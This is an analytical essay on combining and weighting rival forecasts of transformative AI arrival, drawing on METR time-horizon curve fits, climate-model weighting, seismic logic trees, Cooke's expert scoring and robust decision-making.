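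The study's forecasts were very different from forecasts of AI timelines. The researchers chose variables that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years, and each forecaster judged many countries. Transformative AI is a single event in a field that is changing very fast. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that the study had small samples, a crude measure of expertise and forecasters who had little time to think. The experts' advantage also depends on how history turned out. It grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war.

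They also describe how a forecaster can be right about the short range but wrong about the long range because of faulty arithmetic. If an event has a steady 10% chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A forecaster who says 10% for five years and 12% for 25 is right about the first figure and far too low on the second. Another who says 30% and 40% is less accurate over five years but more accurate over 25. An explicit model compounds the probability correctly, so it avoids this error, but it can still be wrong about whether the risk stays constant.

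Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools agree in advance which observations would count against each of them, and by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. They worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Timeline modellers could do the same for arrival dates, and would have to state their probabilities before anyone knew the results.

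### Curves that fit the same past

The trend in time horizons is the clearest example of models that give similar values for the data so far but different forecasts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, to METR's results for 15 leading AI systems. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. Its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, was in June 2025, so by this account growth had already begun to slow.

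The comparison isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Their sigmoid has an extra parameter, and they scored both curves on the data used to fit them. They also fitted the sigmoid to the time horizons themselves, whereas METR fits its exponential to their logarithms. Fitting logarithms gives a 10% error on a two-minute time horizon the same weight as a 10% error on a two-hour one, so the exponential can miss the longest horizons by many minutes. Those errors count heavily against it when they are measured in squared minutes.

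In an earlier dispute, one analyst reported that a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, fitted METR's data much better than an exponential, with a total squared error of 0.21 against 1.29. *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than* traced the result to the same mismatch in how the curves were fitted. When both were fitted to the time horizons themselves, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbolic's. When both were fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, the hyperbolic again fitted worse. The analyst accepted the correction.

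The sigmoid had less than a tenth of its rival's error on known data, but it failed on new data within months. A simple sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. This one's inflection point was in mid-2025, when the best systems had time horizons of roughly one and a half to two and a quarter hours, so its ceiling was about three to four and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling.

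Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a system's capability as the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, each of which follows its own sigmoid. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos. That is just before the two projections separate, so the data up to then are weak evidence for choosing between them.

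The reanalysis of METR's data that produced the 80% figures above similarly compares four curves, all fitted by the same method. Using data on systems up to GPT-5.2, it found little difference in how well the curves predicted observations left out of the fit. The table gives the average dates at which each curve reaches two very long time horizons at 50% success.

| Growth in time horizon | One month | 125 years |
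|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, here faster than exponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic in the logarithm, faster than exponential | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levels off | almost never | almost never |

The analyst also tried a curve with a singularity, a date at which the time horizon becomes infinite. Fitting the curve to the data barely changed the analyst's initial estimate of that date, so the data contained almost no information about it.

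Epoch AI compared eight curves with a test closer to real forecasting. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, scored it on the following six months, and repeated this with more of the record included each time. For the three measures that showed acceleration, two straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate. The test measures accuracy six months ahead, but the curves in the table above disagree mainly about what happens years ahead.

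### How long would it take to see acceleration?

More data would eventually distinguish steady exponential growth from accelerating growth, but perhaps not soon enough. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long this would take in a simple mathematical model where AI improves in steps of equal size. Under one hypothesis, the steps arrive at a constant average rate. Under the other, each step makes the next one come sooner, until progress becomes infinite at a finite date, though the model would stop describing reality before then.

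The observer wants at most a 5% chance of error whichever hypothesis is true. If each step raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, and ℓ is small, the number of steps needed is about

3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

The table shows their results for steps of different sizes, with AI initially doubling in capability about every 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until then | Average time left |
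|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The observer has plenty of warning when progress comes in many small steps, but a few large steps provide so few observations that the observer learns the answer only near the end. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, not forecasts of AI. The setting is also unrealistically favourable, because the observer sees every improvement and knows both the initial rate and the exact acceleration to look for. They estimate that not knowing the initial rate would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%.

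Even clear acceleration would not show whether progress is heading for a singularity, where it becomes infinite in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes doubling time from generation time, the time that one round of AI improving its successor takes. If each round brings a bigger gain but still takes three months, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but progress never becomes infinite. A singularity requires the rounds to get shorter fast enough. In Li and colleagues' model, too, any fixed delay before improvements come into use prevents a singularity. A modeller who assumes a singularity should therefore get little credit for predicting shorter doubling times, since a model without one predicts them too.

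### Observations that would separate current models

The best questions are those on which rival forecasts differ most. The next table compares three such questions, assuming two models that start with equal weights. The answer to a question then changes each model's weight by, on average, half the gap between the probabilities the two models gave. The probabilities in the first row assume that the uncertainty in the reanalysis is roughly normally distributed.

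| Observation | Forecasts compared | Probabilities | Average change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of one month by the end of 2027 | Quadratic and steady exponential curves | 60% and 1% | 0.30 |
| Automated Coder by April 2030 | Kokotajlo and Lifland in August 2026 | 90% and 50% | 0.20 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | Domain experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 9% and 1% | 0.04 |

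A time horizon of one month would be the most informative result, and it would come early enough to be useful. If AI reached it by the end of 2027, the quadratic curve's weight would rise from 0.50 to about 0.98. If not, the exponential's would rise to about 0.71. But METR's test already had too few long tasks in early 2026, and human experts had to estimate the lengths of 29% of the tasks because there were no usable timings. Without new tasks that take people weeks, the measurement will probably be too uncertain to move the weights that far.

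AI's effect on the speed of research is a better test of the AI Futures Model, because the model's dates depend directly on that effect. Forecasters already disagree about its size. Tadepalli estimated from OpenAI's survey that AI makes researchers 1.3 times as fast, while Cotra's estimate for Anthropic was around 10. Repeating METR's investigation at several companies, using the same method and collecting each modeller's probabilities beforehand, would test these views much better than another year of benchmark scores. Recording how long each round of AI development takes would also help, since that bears on whether progress can keep accelerating.

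Revenue is easier to measure than either of these, but it can still surprise forecasters. The 421 survey respondents' median forecast for the leading companies' combined annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, about half the actual figure. If revenue keeps growing about fourfold a year, models that extrapolate this growth will gain weight over models in which revenue levels off. Continued growth would be good evidence about AI's commercial success, but the revenue at which AI could replace a company's programmers would still be a guess.

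## How do other fields weight models whose target is still unobserved?

People in other fields also need weights before they can observe what their models forecast. Climate scientists project temperatures for the end of the century, and many now weight models by how well they reproduce the past. Earthquake engineers estimate how strongly the ground might shake once in 10,000 years, and they rely on expert panels that follow a set procedure to assign weights. Risk analysts score experts on questions with known answers and weight them by the results.

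### Weighting climate models

Climate research centres run their models on the same scenarios and pool the results. For years they mostly weighted each model equally, a practice called model democracy. Knutti (2010) asked whether they were ready to stop weighting models equally, and traced the phrase "the end of model democracy" to a 2006 meeting of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel.

Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, point out that weighting climate models equally assumes they are reasonably independent, equally plausible and scattered around the truth, with a range that matches our uncertainty. Strictly speaking, none of these assumptions holds. Many models share code, and all of them may leave out the same process. Some reproduce today's climate far worse than others. A few simulate almost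 no September Arctic sea ice today, which makes them useless for projecting when the ice will disappear.

Knutti and colleagues give less weight to a model if it is far from the observations or close to another model. Before rescaling so that the weights sum to 1, the weight of model i is

wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/a²) / [1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/b²)]

Dᵢ is the distance between model i's output and the observations, such as the typical error in its temperature map. Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the outputs of models i and j. The constant a sets how quickly weight falls as a model's error grows, and b sets how similar two models must be to count as near-copies. The denominator is roughly the number of versions of the model in the set, so it is 1 for a model unlike any other and 2 for a model with one exact copy.

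Suppose models A and B are identical and project 5°C of warming, while model C is very different and projects 3°C. The distance from the observations is 0.6 for A and B, and 0.4 for C.

| Weighting | A and B together | C | Average warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 0.67 | 0.33 | 4.3°C |
| Correcting for the copy only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.0°C |
| Both corrections, a = 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 3.9°C |
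| Both corrections, a = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 3.6°C |
| Both corrections, a = 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 3.1°C |

The result depends heavily on the parameter a. Climate scientists choose it with a perfect model test, in which they treat one model as the real climate. They weight the other models by how well they match that model's past, then check whether the weighted range contains its future, and repeat this with every model. If a is too small, a few models get nearly all the weight and the range too often fails to contain that future. For Arctic sea ice, Knutti and colleagues found that a had to be at least 0.37. Using only one model per institution raised this minimum to 0.57, which would make the projected ranges about 20% wider.

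In *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* (2020), Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues applied the method to 33 models' projections of global temperature. They chose b by comparing repeated runs of the same model, which differ only in their starting conditions and so should count as copies. To test the weights, they treated each of 27 older models in turn as the real climate. Weighting improved the forecasts of those models' future warming by about 17% on average, but made them worse in about 15% of cases.

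With real observations, the best model got a weight of 0.13, compared with 0.03 under equal weighting, and the three worst got about 0.001 each. The weighting lowered the projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 under high emissions from 4.1°C to 3.7°C.

According to Grusdt (2026), climate scientists now widely accept that models need to be weighted for performance and independence. But Knutti and colleagues say that equal weights may be safest when nobody knows which observations matter for the projection. They add that weighting models by irrelevant observations amounts to weighting them at random, which does little harm unless there are few models.

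There are few timeline models. If we draw weights at random for the five models from 2023, with every set of weights that sums to 1 equally likely, the mixture's probability of arrival by 2050 has a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points. With 33 models whose forecasts were just as spread out, the standard deviation would be only 2.6 points.

### Discounting models that run too hot

Such weights have mattered most for the latest generation of climate models, CMIP6. Scientists often summarise a model by its climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. In 2013 the IPCC had put the likely range at 1.5 to 4.5°C, but 10 of the first 29 CMIP6 models had sensitivities above 4.5°C.

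*Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models* (Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues, 2020) compares each model's simulated warming since 1981 with its future warming. Under high emissions, the correlation across models was 0.92 for the middle of the century and 0.86 for the end. Most of the models that projected high warming had also warmed faster than the real world. Adjusting for the observed trend lowered the median projection for warming at the end of the century, relative to 1850–1900, from 4.69°C to 4.15°C.

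A correlation between past and future warming across models could easily be a coincidence, so Tokarska and colleagues required a physical explanation. If a model's feedbacks amplify warming strongly, they do so in both the past and the future, as long as greenhouse gases are the main cause of warming in both periods. The trend since 1850 doesn't meet that condition, because air pollution also cooled the planet by an uncertain amount. A model with too much warming from greenhouse gases and too much cooling from pollution can still match the observed total. Pollution's cooling effect has changed little since about 1980, so the trend since then is a cleaner test. The correlation also appeared in the previous generation of models. *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* (Liang, Gillett and Monahan, 2020) also found that models' warming from 1970 to 2014 was well correlated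 with their future warming.

For its 2021 warming projections, the IPCC averaged three studies that had adjusted climate models to fit past temperatures, then combined the result with a simpler model based on other evidence about climate sensitivity. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) reports that this gave 15–29% less warming by 2100 than the plain average of the models, depending on the scenario. It also found that researchers could get nearly the same projections by dropping the 40% of models whose short-term response to carbon dioxide was outside the IPCC's likely range. It suggests still using the hot models to study unlikely but very damaging outcomes, since a sensitivity above 5°C has a probability of more than 5%.

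Other climate scientists objected, including Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and three colleagues in *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (2022). Two of those five later contributed to *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming and biased warming-based constraints* (Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues, 2024), which found a serious problem with the correction. Armour and colleagues accept that the correlation has a sound physical basis, but also require that the models not all get the relationship wrong in the same way.

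Armour and colleagues argue that regional ocean temperatures can distort tests of climate models against past warming. Since 1981 the eastern Pacific and Southern Oceans have cooled, while the models generally show them warming. These regions strongly affect how much heat the planet loses to space, so their cooling slowed global warming. Armour and colleagues replaced the simulated sea temperatures in eight models with observed ones. By their estimate, even the high-sensitivity models would then have warmed at about the observed rate, and the correlation between past warming and sensitivity nearly disappeared. The high-sensitivity models may therefore have failed the test because of where their oceans warmed, which wouldn't show that their sensitivity is too high. *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming* also concludes that natural swings in the Pacific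 can bias this kind of correction.

A perfect model test can't detect an error that the models share, because the pretend climate comes from a model with the same error. A better test would be to weight the models on data up to 1990 and compare their forecast for 2020 with the observed climate. Knutti and colleagues say this is rarely possible, partly because the early data are poor and modellers have already used the later data to build their models.

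### When wrong weights cost more than right ones gain

In *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*, Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010) found that wrong weights often lose more than the best weights could gain.

We can reproduce the basic result with two unbiased models whose errors are uncorrelated. Let r be the worse model's mean squared error divided by the better model's. The best weights multiply the mean squared error of the equal-weight combination by

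4r/(1 + r)²

If r is 2, this is 0.89, so the best weights reduce the error by 11%. Swapping the two weights raises it by 33%. Choosing the weights at random also raises it by 33% on average, whatever r is. The best weights reduce the error by as much as random weights raise it when the worse model's mean squared error is about 3.7 times the better model's.

In *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, Weigel describes a test of two seasonal forecasting systems using 40 years of hindcasts. Equal weights did better than either system alone, and weights estimated from all 40 years did better still. With less than 20 years of data, the estimated weights did worse than equal ones, so the forecast combination puzzle also occurs with physical models.

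Climate projections have no comparable set of outcomes. A model's strengths may also change, because an approximation that works today can fail in a warmer world. Weigel doesn't rule out good weights in principle, but for these reasons he considers equal weights safer for many long-range projections, unless what we observe is clearly related to what we want to predict. The hot-model correction seemed to meet this condition until Armour and colleagues questioned it.

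### Logic trees for earthquake hazard

Designers of a nuclear plant need to know the yearly chance of shaking strong enough to damage it, which may be 1 in 10,000 or less. Instruments have recorded earthquakes for little more than a century, so nobody can check such an estimate against one site's records. Specialists also disagree about which faults are active, how large their earthquakes can be and how quickly shaking weakens with distance.

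Engineers organise these disagreements in a logic tree. Each node is an uncertain question, its branches are the possible answers, and the weights on those branches sum to 1. Each path through the tree is a complete hazard model, whose weight is the product of the branch weights along it. The next table shows a tree with two nodes.

| Fault model | Ground-motion model | Weight of path | Yearly chance of damaging shaking |
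|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.6) | 1 (0.7) | 0.42 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A (0.6) | 2 (0.3) | 0.18 | 5 in 10,000 |
| B (0.4) | 1 (0.7) | 0.28 | 0.2 in 10,000 |
| B (0.4) | 2 (0.3) | 0.12 | 1 in 10,000 |

The weighted average is 1.5 in 10,000, and 60% of it comes from the second path, which has only 18% of the weight. This sensitivity to low-weight paths caused a problem in the 1980s, when two large studies gave very different average hazards for the same nuclear sites in the eastern United States, although their medians were much closer. One expert's ground-motion model had a large influence on the higher averages.

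American regulators and the power industry then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which published a procedure in 1997. The procedure separates proponents, who argue for a model, from evaluators, who must consider every model impartially and assign the weights. In the more formal versions, participants review the data at the first workshop, proponents defend their models against each other at the second, and evaluators see how their provisional weights affect the hazard estimate at the third. The evaluators must document their reasoning, and a separate panel reviews both that reasoning and the process. The evaluators aim to represent the full range of views that informed specialists could defend, without forcing a consensus.

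Engineers still disagree about what the weights mean. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued in 2005 that they are ratings of relative merit rather than probabilities, because the branches usually overlap and never cover every possibility. They therefore questioned basing designs on the weighted average. Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro defended the average and treated the weights as subjective probabilities. Roger Musson later proposed that a weight is the probability that a model is the best one available, which avoids calling any model true.

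The disagreement has practical consequences. Frank Scherbaum and Nicolas Kuehn showed in 2011 that if experts rate each model's quality and then rescale the ratings to sum to 1, the weights matter less as the number of models grows. Suppose the best model scores 9 out of 10 and every other model scores 6. With two models, the best gets a weight of 0.60. With ten, it gets only 0.14, and changing its score hardly affects the hazard estimate. An analyst could mistake that stability for evidence that the result is robust. Scherbaum and Kuehn want experts to treat the weights as probabilities from the start.

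Epoch AI rescaled its reviewers' ratings in the same way. The effect is moderate with five models but would grow if someone added every published variant.

AI forecasters could easily copy the separation of proponents from evaluators. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the same few people build the model, argue for its methods and assign the weights. A logic tree would also let evaluators weight forecasts of effective compute separately from guesses about how much transformative AI would need. But the earthquake procedure provides no evidence that evaluators choose accurate weights. Engineers can at least compare ground-motion models with recordings of many smaller earthquakes, while AI forecasters have no comparable smaller events for testing timeline models.

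### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight experts by measured performance even when the question of interest has no known answer. The experts also answer seed questions from their own field, often about ten. The analyst knows the answers or will know them soon, but the experts don't. Analysts have used the method for nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea level by 2100.

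For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the observed shares sᵢ. With N seed questions, the mismatch is

2N Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. A low score therefore means luck is a poor explanation for the expert's errors.

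The information score rewards narrow ranges. The analyst sets a background range for each question, slightly wider than the span of all the experts' estimates and the true answer. If rᵢ is the share of the background range that the expert puts in interval i, the information score for that question is

Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

when the background treats all values as equally likely. The analyst averages this over the questions, multiplies it by the calibration score, and rescales the products to get the weights. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff get no weight.

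The table shows three experts who each answer ten seed questions. It assumes that every expert's ranges always cover the same share of the background range and are centred in it, with the median at the midpoint.

| Expert | Answers in the four intervals | Share of background range covered | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 40% | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
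| 2 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 10% | 0.10 | 1.76 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 5% | 0.002 | 2.38 | 0.01 |

Expert 3 is the most precise but gets almost no weight, because six of the ten answers fell outside the expert's ranges. Calibration scores can vary by many factors of ten, while information scores usually vary much less, so experts gain little by sounding more certain than they are.

Analysts rarely learn the answers to the real questions, so they test the method on the seed questions, calculating weights from some and scoring the combined forecast on the rest. Robert Clemen did this for 14 studies in 2008 and found no clear advantage over equal weights. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 later studies, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33, which would happen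 by chance about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good.

This is the best evidence in any of the three fields that weighting by measured performance can beat equal weighting when data are scarce. The gain came from narrower forecasts, which were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones on held-out questions but had a calibration score only about 75% as high. Someone whose main worry is overconfidence about AI timelines might still prefer equal weights.

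Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that experts who do well on seed questions may not do well on the questions that matter. Splitting the seed questions can't answer this objection, because both parts contain only questions whose answers the analyst knows. An expert on ice sheets may estimate last year's melting accurately and still misjudge whether an ice sheet will collapse. The gap between the seed questions and the questions that matter looks even wider for AI. Seed questions would probably concern benchmarks, revenue or computing power over a year or two, and in the forecasting tournament described above, short-run accuracy had almost no relation to views on long-run risk.

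The calibration score also treats the seed questions as independent. Suppose AI progress is somewhat faster than a forecaster expected, so that seven of ten answers fall between the median and the 95th percentile and three fall above it. The forecaster's calibration score would be about 0.0007, even though all ten errors might have the same cause. Seed questions about AI need to cover different causes of progress, or the score will treat one surprise as many separate errors.

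Cooke's method is also easier to apply to forecasters than to their models, because some timeline models can't answer seed questions at all.

### Why these methods are harder to use for AI

A climate model produces temperatures for thousands of places, so scientists can measure how far it is from observations and from other models. Brunner and colleagues found that models with similar temperature and pressure maps were often already known to share code or origins. A timeline model may produce only a distribution over arrival dates. If we measured distance by those dates, the weighting formula would treat independent methods that agree as copies and cut their weights. Knutti and colleagues recognise this problem for climate models too, but consider it minor because real copies are much closer to each other than models are to the observations.

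Climate models also simulate the same planet and rely on much of the same physics, so Tokarska and colleagues had reason to expect a model's past warming to be related to its future warming. Biological anchors relies on training computation and the phase transitions model on economic history, so they share no comparable mechanism. No theory implies that the one that better predicts next year's revenue should also give the better arrival date.

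Five models are also too few to test for such a relation. If two quantities are unrelated, their correlation will be above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 39% of the time across five models, compared with about 0.5% of the time across 30. For example, the correlation between the five models' probabilities of arrival by 2030 and by 2100 is −0.06, but leaving out the emulation model raises it to 0.83.

The useful data series for AI are also short. Tokarska and colleagues had more than three decades of warming during which pollution's effect was nearly constant. AI has had no comparable period, because reasoning models changed the trend around 2024 and AI may since have begun to speed up its own development. A longer series would mix periods with different causes of progress, so a model could match the total for the wrong reasons, like a climate model with two errors that cancel.

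Thousands of simulations from one timeline model can't replace a large set of different models. All the simulated futures that Lifland and colleagues filtered in November came from the same equations. The climate correction drew on dozens of models from many institutions and was still vulnerable to an error they shared. The AI forecast has much less protection against that kind of error.

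## What can be reported when no set of weights can be defended?

A forecaster who can't justify any weights can publish the models' forecasts side by side without combining them, because a combined figure looks better supported than it is. Epoch AI's staff weights give a 29% chance of arrival by 2050, but the reviewers' separate weights gave chances from 16% to 41%. Epoch AI warns that the result is even more sensitive to the method of averaging. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, as Epoch AI did for the forecasts made without a model, lowers the five models' combined figure from 29% to 24% with the same staff weights.

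A report that gives no weights can still include results that hold for every set of weights, and results that hold for every set that meets a condition most people would accept.

### What holds for any weights

A weighted mixture is an average, so its probability can't be lower than the lowest model's or higher than the highest's. Whatever weights we choose, a mixture of the five models from 2023 gives a chance of arrival between 1% and 8% by 2030, 8% and 47% by 2050, and 15% and 88% by 2100. Averaging odds instead of probabilities gives the same limits.

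The 2030 range is narrow enough to be useful. Anyone who only needed to know whether the chance was below 10% under these models didn't need to settle the weights. More recent forecasts can also disagree without making weights necessary. In Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast, the chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030 was about 90%, and in Lifland's it was just over 50%. A company that would start preparing at 20% doesn't have to choose between them.

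The limits for different years can't be read together as one forecast. For example, a mixture gives 1% by 2030 only if all the weight is on the emulation model, which gives 88% by 2100. The range measures only how far the listed models disagree. A sixth model with an 80% chance of arrival by 2050 would stretch the 2050 range to 8–80%, and an error common to all the models could put the right answer outside the range.

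### Narrowing the range

Weak conditions on the weights are easier to defend than exact weights. The table adds three of them, one at a time.

| Conditions on the weights | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1–8% | 8–47% | 15–88% |
| No model gets more than half | 2–7% | 8–36% | 18–83% |
| Also, no model gets more than biological anchors | 4–7% | 19–36% | 34–83% |
| Also, the emulation model gets no more than semi-informative priors | 4–7% | 19–33% | 34–66% |

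To find the lowest 2050 figure in the third row, we move as much weight as possible away from biological anchors. That model must keep at least as much weight as any other, so the best we can do is to share the weight equally between it and the three models with the lowest probabilities:

(47 + 11 + 8 + 8)/4 = 18.5%

Including the emulation model, at 25%, would raise this average.

Each condition still needs a reason. The first rests on the view that no untested model should outweigh all the others together, but three of Epoch AI's eight reviewers gave biological anchors more than half the weight. Two others ranked semi-informative priors above biological anchors, which violates the second condition. All eight reviewers' weights satisfy the third condition, and the emulation model's failed projections of computing power support it. On its own, though, the third condition leaves the 2050 range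 at 8–47%, and the first two, which are disputed, narrow the range more.

### How much weight would change a decision?

Someone with a decision to make can calculate the probabilities at which the best choice changes. Suppose that transformative AI would cost a government $10 billion if it arrived by 2050 and the country was unprepared. Partial preparation costs $1 billion and would halve the loss, saving $5 billion, so it is worth buying if the chance of arrival by 2050 is above 20%. Full preparation costs $3 billion and would prevent the whole loss. The extra $2 billion would save another $5 billion, so full preparation is better than partial if the chance is above 40%.

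Let T be the threshold and q the probability given by the other four models combined, both in percent. The mixture reaches the threshold when the weight on biological anchors is

(T − q)/(47 − q)

| Where the rest of the weight goes | q | Weight needed for partial preparation | Weight needed for full preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights-based or phase transitions model | 8% | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Equally among the other four | 13% | 0.21 | 0.79 |
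| Emulation model | 25% | 0 | 0.68 |

If the biological anchors model gets a weight of at least 0.31, partial preparation is worthwhile however we divide the remaining weight. Seven of the eight reviewers gave it 0.40 or more, so they would approve the spending, although their estimates for 2050 ranged from 25% to 41%. Only the reviewer who gave it 0.14 would refuse. Full preparation requires a weight of at least 0.68 even on the most favourable assumption about the other models, and only one reviewer's weights justify it.

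The government therefore only has to decide whether the weight is above 0.31, which is much easier than finding the right weight. The method helps less when the threshold falls in the middle of the range of opinion. If the threshold were 30%, three reviewers would be above it and five below, and they would be arguing about weights again.

### Planning without a best estimate

Policy analysts developed a similar approach for deep uncertainty, where people don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes) proposes asking which actions today would serve our long-term interests instead of what the long-term future will bring. The method, robust decision-making, starts from a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts run the plan through a very large number of plausible futures, identify the conditions in which it fails,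 and revise it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends the method when conventional decision analysis isn't enough because the future is too hard to predict.

An early study by Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes alone with a combination of taxes and subsidies for clean technology. They chose 1,611 sets of values for the 30 uncertain inputs in their economic model. All were consistent with history from 1950 to 2000, but they produced emissions for the middle of this century that differed by up to a factor of ten. Taxes alone did best if climate damage was low and new technology spread easily. The combination did better otherwise, and lost little when taxes alone were best. Robalino and Lempert then plotted which policy was better for each probability of the conditions that favored taxes alone, so readers could see what they would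 have to believe to prefer that policy. The weights in the table above serve the same purpose for timeline models.

One common way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the best plan would have cost. The table applies this measure to the government's choice, counting both spending and expected loss in billions of dollars.

| Plan | Expected cost at 8% | Expected cost at 47% | Largest regret |
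|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0.8 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Partial preparation | 1.4 | 3.35 | 0.6 |
| Full preparation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

A plan's regret is always largest at one end of the range, so these figures cover every possible set of weights. Partial preparation is never more than $0.6 billion worse than the best plan, which makes it the safest choice for someone with no opinion about the models.

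But this rule gives the most extreme models great influence. Suppose someone publishes a sixth model that puts the chance of arrival by 2050 at 90%. Including it, even without assigning it a weight, raises the largest regret for partial preparation to 2.5. Full preparation then becomes the recommended plan, because its largest regret is still 2.2.

### RAND's advice on AGI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues give similar advice about AGI. They find that there are no resolved forecasts, that small teams build the influential models, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. The usual measures of progress also soon stop being useful. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, close to human experts. They also find no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers' knowledge of the subject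 against superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

It therefore recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios, as defence planners do when they prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Some preparations are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems. Others depend on the date, and planners should say so and revisit them as evidence comes in. Security measures should respond to what an AI system does in tests, before it is released. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on employment are visible, provided governments build the programmes beforehand.

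The review suggests reconsidering long timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. The review expresses more doubt about attaching automatic responses to such thresholds, because policy didn't change much after AI passed several that had once seemed remarkable.

Sarma and colleagues also want to improve the models. They propose that independent researchers replicate biological anchors and test which inputs change its dates most. They want others to build competing models with different structures, and "red teams" to construct scenarios in which the leading forecasts fail. A shared record of each model's assumptions would show where the dates diverge. Such reviews could reveal errors like those titotal found.

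Their other main proposal is a series of forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. In a similar experiment that Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. By the second year the AI researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. The review's aim is to convert such records into weights for longer-term forecasts, but it describes the method for doing so as an open problem. The evidence that short-run accuracy carries over to views of the distant future is weak, so the tournaments would probably be more useful for deciding when to revise a plan than for setting weights. They also take time, and according to the review, most of its proposals will come too late to matter if AGI arrives within a few years.

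### Sets of probabilities

Philosophers and statisticians can avoid choosing a single probability by representing a person's opinion as a set of probability distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee whose members each hold one of the distributions. The lowest and highest probabilities that the set's distributions give an event are called the lower and upper envelopes. If the set contains every mixture of the five timeline models, the envelopes for arrival by 2050 are 8% and 47%.

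One argument for using sets of probabilities is that a single number can't show how much evidence it is based on. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses should give heads a probability of 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may also say 0.5, because they have no reason to favour either side. A set can represent the first opinion as 0.5 and the second as every value from 0 to 1.

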